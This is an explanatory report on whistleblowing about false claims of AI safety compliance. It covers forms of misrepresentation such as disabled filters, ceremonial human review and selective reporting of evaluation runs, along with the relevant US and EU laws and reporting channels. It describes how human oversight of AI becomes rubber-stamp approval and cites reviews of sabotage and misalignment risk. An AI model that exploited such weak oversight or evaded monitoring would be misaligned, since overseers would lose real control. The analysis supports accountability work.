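# Whistleblowing on False Claims of AI Safety Compliance: Channels, Legal Protection and the Problem of Evidence

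## What counts as misrepresenting AI safety compliance, and who is placed to notice it?

Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing in an organisation to someone who can act on it. The whistleblower usually works there, or used to. Some writers keep the word for disclosures to outsiders. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, for example, uses "internal reporting" for telling a colleague or manager and "external whistle blowing" for going to the press or a government agency. California's law on frontier AI protects certain reports to a manager as well as reports to the authorities, so the wider sense is more useful when discussing AI companies.

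The suspected wrongdoing is a false claim about safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a good deal about how they keep those models from causing serious harm. The main document is the safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California now requires large developers to follow theirs and can fine them up to a million dollars per violation.

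Safety compliance means meeting the legal requirements, or the company's own published commitments, for limiting the risks of an AI system. A misrepresentation is a statement about safety practice that is false or misleading by omission. Many such statements concern human oversight, which is review by people who can understand, stop or correct what an AI system does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as a control that lets someone stop, override or ignore the system, so an employee who can only watch the system is not exercising oversight.

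### Four forms of misrepresentation

Lowmoor, a hypothetical company, sells access to a language model and states in its framework that a filter screens every conversation for help with making biological weapons.

In the plainest case, the filter is not running. Lowmoor may never have built it, or an engineer may have turned it off for business customers because it slowed replies, while Lowmoor still promises "every conversation" in the framework on its website. This form of misrepresentation leaves the least room for argument, since the filter either ran on a given conversation or did not.

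A safeguard can also exist in name only. Lowmoor truthfully states that a person reviews every risky action its coding agents propose, but the reviewer approves all of them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in the use of language models, calls this ceremonial review and contrasts it with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough to look right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent, or one every 96 seconds over an eight-hour day, and approved the freezing of customers' accounts. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight".

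Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has measured how attention declines with repetition. Its programming tool, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were users of a product rather than a company's safety reviewers, and they had no projects of their own at stake. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But the artificial setting does not readily explain the fall, because it was equally artificial at the start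 and the end of a session.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering rejection rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time each review takes and the reviewer's freedom to refuse. It adds that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight either. This form of misrepresentation is hard to challenge because Lowmoor's sentence can be literally true. The sentence misleads because readers take "reviews" to mean that the reviewer could say no, and sometimes would.

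Selective reporting also works through omission. Before a release, Lowmoor runs a test of weapons knowledge five times with different prompts. Twice the model scores above the level at which the framework calls for extra safeguards. The system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, accurately reports the three lower scores but leaves out the two higher ones. No company reports every run, and some runs fail for technical reasons, so an omission is a misrepresentation only when the missing results would change the reader's conclusion.

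The last form concerns procedure. Lowmoor's framework requires a safety committee to approve a risk assessment before any release. Lowmoor releases a model on a Tuesday and the committee meets that Friday, but the minutes are dated the Monday before the release. To anyone who opens the file a year later, Lowmoor will appear to have followed its framework. If the minutes had been dated correctly, Lowmoor would have broken its framework but not lied about it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework or for lying about it, but the two accusations require different proof.

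### The three parts of an allegation

Anyone who alleges misrepresentation has to show what the company stated, what it did, and that the gap between the two was material and known to the people who made the statement. A gap is material if it is important enough to affect the decisions of those who rely on the statement.

A real case shows how much depends on what a company knew. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a long failure in its protections against biological weapons, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes in detail. Anthropic first released models with blocking filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal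 use had disabled both the filters and the logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. In February 2026, while the filters were still off on those platforms, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low.

The statement and the practice plainly diverged, but whether the gap was material is a closer question. Anthropic used a model to search the transcripts and marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It nevertheless changed its verdict on February from "very low" to "low", and a gap that changes a headline rating is hard to call immaterial,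 even if it caused no harm.

On the public record, an accusation of deceit would fail because nothing shows that Anthropic knew its February report was wrong. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", which describes an oversight, and the company later published the error itself. As far as outsiders can tell, it was an honest mistake. California's ban on false safety statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

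To an insider, though, a mistake and a misrepresentation can look identical. An engineer who noticed the disabled filter in January 2026 could not have known what the people drafting the February report knew. Telling them would have been useful either way, because they could then have corrected the draft, and publishing the same assurance anyway would no longer have been a mistake.

Disagreeing with a company's safety policy is different from showing that the company misrepresented its compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure the strength of the companies' commitments, not whether the companies kept them. A researcher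 who finds a company's thresholds reckless may be right even if everything the company has published is true. Criticism of a company's reasoning does not necessarily allege misrepresentation either. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That is a serious criticism, but it does not accuse Anthropic of misstating what it did.

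Weak promises make misrepresentation harder to identify. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks qualify major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a company has promised only to consider a pause, it is hard to show that it broke that promise.

A company that changes its policy in public is not misrepresenting its compliance either. Anthropic lists the versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with their effective dates and marked-up comparisons with the previous text. Three of them took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The Next Web reports that one threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give such people significant uplift but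 do not meet the new threshold. Critics can fairly call that a retreat, but they can see it because the company published it. A company could be accused of misrepresentation if it followed a looser rule while its website still showed the stricter one, or if it judged its conduct in spring by a text that it adopted in summer. A reporter therefore needs the version in force on the day in question. That version is not always easy to find. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without a change log or a clear justification.

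### Who sees the statement and who sees the practice

The people who write a company's safety statements are usually not the people who run its safeguards, so each group has only a partial view. In a small company, the same person may do both.

| Group | View of the statement | View of the practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researchers | Often draft or check the passages on their own tests | Every run of those tests, including runs that the company does not publish; less of what happens after release |
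| Engineers who run monitoring | Usually the finished text, if they read it | Which filters run, on which traffic, and what the logs record |
| Contracted human reviewers | The published text | Their own instructions, workload and decisions |
| Policy and legal staff | The drafts, and the reasons for changes | What other teams tell them |
| Outside evaluators | Drafts or finished reports, depending on the agreement | The materials, staff and systems that the company opens to them |
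| Customers | The published text and any assurances in their contracts | How the product behaves in their own use |
| The public | The published text | How public products behave, and incidents that come to light |

Even the people who carry out oversight see different parts of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that evaluates job applicants. A hiring manager decides whether to rely on it for each person, a technician monitors its aggregate performance, and compliance officers assess reported fairness problems. The manager knows how carefully she reads each recommendation, but the technician's figures may look good even if she doesn't read the recommendations.

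Contractors are even further from the drafting. Outside vendors supplied Anthropic's feedback workers, any of whom might have encountered a model that answered a question the public version would have blocked. To recognise a false safety claim, the worker would have needed to know that the company meant the filters to cover the platform. Policy and legal staff know what a sentence is supposed to convey and who softened it, but they depend on engineers to tell them whether it is true, and an engineer may not think to mention a particular platform unless someone asks about it.

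Outside evaluators come closest to seeing both what a company claims and what it does, although the terms of their reviews vary. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. For a review of a later report, METR (2026) received five passages withheld from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact that review, but reviewers who have only the report cannot compare it with the practice it describes.

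An evaluator with more access may still be unable to show others what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rested on a high level of access, and METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Evaluators who come only to test a model see less. Kodama and Chen note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least twenty business days of access before release and asks companies to supply adequate documentation. That may be enough to measure what a model can do, but it would not reveal a filter that is off on a contractor platform.

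Customers and the public mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that outsiders know even less about models used only inside a company. This lack of information is a large part of the case for whistleblowing in the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public information-sharing as key means of checking what companies publish.

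Some insiders can read the full statement. Anthropic (2025) made the redacted passages of its pilot risk report available to its technical employees generally, to METR, and to an internal team that stress-tests such reports. An engineer there could compare the text with the systems she ran, but she would still know little about her colleagues' systems or about what had been removed between drafts.

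For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal message channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports. It found the section largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A model's verdict on its own maker's report is weak assurance, as the review acknowledged. But few human employees could have made the same comparison, because it requires access to the draft, the incident files and the code, and AI companies often limit employees to the information their own work requires.

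## When is a false statement about AI safety against the law?

No single law forbids every false statement about AI safety. If Lowmoor falsely claims that its weapons filter screens every conversation, whether it breaks the law depends on its size, where it operates and who relies on the claim. California has had a statute aimed at this kind of statement since January 2026. Elsewhere, an accusation usually has to rely on older laws against deceiving consumers, investors or the government.

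### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, which are those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and a company that learned to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions need updating.

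A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, but the company decides what to say about each. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

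SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework." These bans are not limited to published documents, so a statement in an interview or a letter to a customer could count.

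The ban applies to statements about catastrophic risk, which is a narrower subject than AI safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The ban covers Lowmoor's claim about its weapons filter but almost certainly not a false claim that its chatbot is good for lonely teenagers, although consumer law may cover that.

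The good-faith exception exempts a statement from the ban if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, and a Lowmoor executive who sincerely believed that the filter was running, but never asked anyone, meets only the first. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while its filters were off on contractor platforms. If the models concerned were large enough for the statute to cover, the same issue would arise, namely whether Anthropic should reasonably have checked those platforms before rating its risk as "very low".

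The exception covers only false statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that clause contains no reference to good faith or materiality. An honest mistake that left Lowmoor's filter off would still be a violation. A breach of the framework is usually the easier accusation for a whistleblower to support, because it requires the framework and the logs but no proof of what the executives knew.

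A case can still fail because of how the law defines a term. Under SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it. If Lowmoor had promised filters on its "deployed" models, it could argue that the promise did not cover a platform for contractors who grade answers.

Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a filter that stays off for eleven months could count as one or many. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause names only the large ones.

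The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving the company's models and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53 and faster reports of serious incidents (within 72 hours instead of 15 days), but Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar. The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups it with the RAISE Act and SB 53 as a law about transparency, safety frameworks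 and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

Neither law covers a false statement that a company made, and stopped making, in 2026. From January 2027, a company that publishes one framework for the whole country may be liable in three states for the same false statement. Congress has considered overriding state rules on AI, and could still override all three laws. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law, and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it.

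The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach and much larger fines. It places safety duties on providers that offer general-purpose models in the EU if the models were trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office can grant waivers. Providers without one have to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. Kodama and Chen note that Meta declined to sign and so has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

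The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is answering the Commission's request for information with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Article 99 separately covers incorrect information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems, with a lower ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for most companies.

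These penalties apply to what a company tells the authorities. A false sentence on Lowmoor's website does not by itself trigger them, though it might break European consumer law. The word "incomplete" fits selective reporting well. If the Commission asked for all results of the weapons test and Lowmoor sent the three low scores without the two high ones, the Commission could call the answer incomplete without having to argue about what an ordinary reader would have inferred.

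### Consumers, investors and the government as a customer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It can apply this ban to claims about AI without a statute specific to AI. Under FTC policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from accessing users' meetings, while holding keys that could have given it access. A company that says its AI system runs a safety filter when it doesn't is similarly claiming a protection that users don't have.

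The difficulty is showing that a false safety claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a customer's decisions. Somebody who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. But a business that connects AI agents to its own systems has good reason to care whether anyone is monitoring those agents. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies wouldn't advertise facts that consumers didn't care about.

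In 2026 the FTC used this authority to investigate safety incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 14 October it sent both companies demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards, which would let it compare what the companies did with what they told customers. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These demands do not establish that either company broke the law, and such demands often end without a case.

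Even a successful FTC case may cost a company little at first. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Zoom settled with the FTC by agreeing to a security programme, without paying anything.

State consumer laws often allow penalties straight away, and the states have been more aggressive. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked a court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. Eight more states sued on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that OpenAI had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California sued in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused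 OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California also called the company a public nuisance in its suit, Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). That claim concerns the danger itself, so it does not depend entirely on proving that OpenAI said something false.

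Securities law protects investors in private companies as well as listed ones. Its main provision, Rule 10b-5, forbids material misstatements and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can seek fines and the return of profits, investors can sue for their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful fraud.

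The SEC's AI cases have so far mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what AI could do. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine. Three months later it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping-app company called Nate, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were completing by hand. The legal analysis would be much the same for a company that advertised human review while a machine approved everything, provided that investors cared about the review.

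They have more reason to care when a company is about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Such warnings help protect a company, but they don't excuse hiding a problem that has already occurred. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. If Lowmoor's prospectus warns that its filters "could fail" and Lowmoor knows they failed last spring, the warning may be a misstatement.

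The False Claims Act applies when the federal government is the customer. It covers companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment or use false records to support them, and makes them liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The Justice Department enforces it, and private individuals can sue on the government's behalf. The closest precedents involve cybersecurity. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. An AI company could face a similar case if it promised an agency that humans would review every risky action, then billed for a service without that review.

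The falsehood has to matter to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if officials know about a violation and keep paying in full, that is strong evidence that the violation was immaterial. A promise on Lowmoor's website that was not in the contract or the bid would be a weak basis for a case.

### What the company has to have known

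These laws treat honest mistakes very differently. Suppose that Lowmoor's filter was off, nobody responsible for its public statements knew this, and the statements were false in a way that was material to the audience each law protects.

| Legal basis | Would the honest mistake excuse Lowmoor? |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53, false statement | Only if the statement was also reasonable |
| SB 53, breach of the framework | The text contains no such excuse |
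| EU AI Act, fines on model providers | Only if Lowmoor was not negligent |
| FTC Act, deception | No, because the FTC need not prove intent |
| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 | Yes, unless Lowmoor was reckless |
| False statement in the registration document for a share offering | No, the company is liable to buyers regardless of fault |
| False Claims Act | Yes, unless Lowmoor was reckless or deliberately avoided finding out |

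An internal warning can change several of these answers. Once an engineer has told the people who draft the prospectus that the filter is off, repeating the claim looks reckless at best. If she told only her manager, the warning is weaker evidence, because Lowmoor can argue that the drafters never heard it.

### Promises that no law requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

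Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord acknowledges that laws might follow, but Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

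A signatory that never hires an outside auditor has therefore broken its promise, but that alone does not break the law. It may break the law if it then says it has kept the promise. Suppose Lowmoor joins the accord, hires no auditor, and tells a hospital the following March that an independent auditor checks its controls. That is a false statement of present fact to a customer, so consumer law can apply. Securities law could apply if Lowmoor made the same statement in a share offering, and the False Claims Act could apply if it did so in a federal bid. Because the accord's controls cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, the statement may also be a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids even if Lowmoor's own framework never mentions the accord.

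For most legal purposes, it matters little whether a promise was voluntary. Zoom had no general duty to offer end-to-end encryption, but it got into trouble for falsely claiming to do so. Duball noted that when Trump was asked who would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Fifteen days later, the FTC sent its demands to two of the companies that had signed.

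### Vague wording, intentions and rewritten frameworks

A general claim is harder to prove false than a specific one. Courts dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", which is praise or reassurance too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Statements about compliance can be puffery too. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Shareholders sued after regulators found widespread failures, but a federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2019 because the statements were too generic. "We take safety extremely seriously" would probably also be too generic, while "A filter screens every conversation" is specific enough to test.

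The law protects statements of opinion more than statements of fact, but not completely. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the Supreme Court considered a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. That statement can mislead even if the belief is sincere, because investors would expect the company to have some proper basis for it. The same reasoning could apply to "we believe the risk is very low" in a prospectus. A company that had run no relevant tests would risk liability, while one that had tested carefully and reached a debatable conclusion would probably be safe.

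A statement of intention is false only if the speaker doesn't mean it at the time. A company may sincerely say in January, "We will pause training if the model crosses this threshold," and abandon that plan in June. To show deception, an accuser would need evidence such as a January message saying that the company would never pause. Congress has also given listed companies extra protection for forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings, but not for those made in initial public offerings. SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty for promises in a company's framework. If the framework includes the promise to pause and the company keeps training after the model crosses the threshold, it has failed to comply, whatever it intended in January.

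But companies write their own frameworks, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for them. A company can be fined for breaking a firm promise but not for making a weak one, so it has a reason to write "may consider". The vague language that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks predates SB 53, but the law rewards it. New York requires more detail, which may help a little. The EU's approach is stronger because the AI Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company can't remove that duty by softening its own document.

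A company may also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but gives no official the power to reject the justification. The company can therefore lawfully follow a new rule for up to 30 days while the old one is still on its website. During that time the old text may mislead readers, and a company that kept citing it to customers would be taking a risk. The 30-day period applies only to changes in the framework itself. If an engineer at Lowmoor switches off the filter because it slows replies, Lowmoor is in breach of its framework, and adopting a new one three weeks later would not make those three weeks compliant.

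## To whom can a concern be reported?

An engineer at Lowmoor who finds the weapons filter switched off can report it to many different people. Her manager could have it running again the same day, but may be the person who switched it off. A California or EU official can't restart the filter but may be able to force Lowmoor to hand over its logs. A journalist can't do either, but a published story may prompt someone who can to act.

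### Inside the company

Telling a manager is quick and needs no procedure. SB 53's employment provisions, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, treat reports to anyone with authority over the employee as whistleblowing, along with reports to certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. But the manager will know who raised the matter and has no duty to report back.

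Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous reporting process. Covered employees are the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths or injuries caused by a model that has escaped control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls them a "select group", and Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) says late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

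To use the process, a covered employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has violated SB 53, for example by making a false statement about its safety framework. The company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The company doesn't need a subpoena to investigate at this stage because it already owns the logs.

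If a report accuses an officer or director, SB 53 doesn't require the company to share it with that person, but doesn't forbid it either. Lowmoor could therefore lawfully tell its chief executive about an accusation against him. SB 53 requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify who should investigate. Anonymity also has limits in a small team. If only four people can see that a filter is off, a detailed report narrows the list of possible authors to four.

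OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is the most detailed published policy. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. They can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, which the compliance team can also use to ask them questions without learning who they are.

OpenAI's policy treats reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns, which matters to someone reporting a false safety claim. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. For a safety concern, the compliance team works with experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior leadership or a board committee, but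 OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation.

OpenAI lists non-compliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. If Lowmoor had the same policy, a report that the filter was off might end with a finding that the right executives had approved the decision. A report that Lowmoor was also telling the public the filter was on would allege a violation of law, which belongs under misconduct.

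The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI criticisms of an earlier version of the policy. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the January version significantly or partially addressed eight of the group's thirteen recommendations, though it doesn't commit OpenAI to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things anyway, and SB 53 binds it regardless of what the policy omits. But employees deciding whether to trust the channel may have only the policy to judge by.

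Anthropic's published policy covers a narrower subject, suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that when the company released it in December 2025, other misconduct was covered by policies that were not yet public. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. Asking informally could help an engineer who has seen one odd setting and doesn't know whether the Responsible Scaling Policy forbids it.

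Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff report anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic substantiates a report involving a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public. The policy itself sets no timetable for replying to the reporter.

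Other companies have disclosed less. In November 2025 Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own and relied on channels in Google's Code of Conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In survey answers collected in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, while the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having no published policy in January 2026. Staff may know more than the public, since SB 53 requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights, for example through a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written one.

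Even a well-written policy does not settle whose interests the recipient serves. The National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. Its reasoning, quoted by AIWI, is that these lawyers must act for the company and have no obligation to pass complaints to the government. OpenAI has given its compliance team the central role, but AIWI found the team's independence from lawyers and executives unclear. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's co-leader Koch (2026) argued that OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers that October exposed the risks of self-policing. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

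### Public authorities

Authorities differ most in what they can force a company to produce.

| Authority | Who may report | Anonymity | What it can compel | What the reporter hears back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Attorney General | Anyone | Confidential during the initial review of a hotline call | Documents and testimony | No required updates |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | No specific rule in SB 53 | Only the reports that developers must file | No required updates |
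| SEC | Anyone | Yes | Documents and testimony | Usually little, because investigations are confidential |
| FTC | Anyone | Yes | Documents, written answers and testimony | No updates on individual reports |
| Members of Congress | Anyone | By agreement with the office | Nothing alone; committees can issue subpoenas | Up to the office |
| European AI Office, whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the provider | Yes | Documents, information and access to models | Progress and questions through a secure inbox |

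California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, and covered employees can use the office's whistleblower hotline. State law requires the office to refer calls to the appropriate authority, which may be another agency. LawAI considers SB 53's major success to be the wider range of issues that employees can now take to authorities. These issues include false statements about a large developer's framework and failures to follow it. The office has already used its powers against a frontier developer. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, after a formal investigation was opened into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

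The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, collects reports of critical safety incidents. A disabled filter that has caused no known harm probably doesn't count as such an incident, even if the company is lying about it. The office must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't name the office as a recipient, although an older California law covers reports to government agencies more generally.

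Large developers must send the office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, according to the California State Assembly analysis. An employee who ran the tests could tell the office if a summary left out the worst results, but only the Attorney General could sue over it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the office and the Attorney General can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

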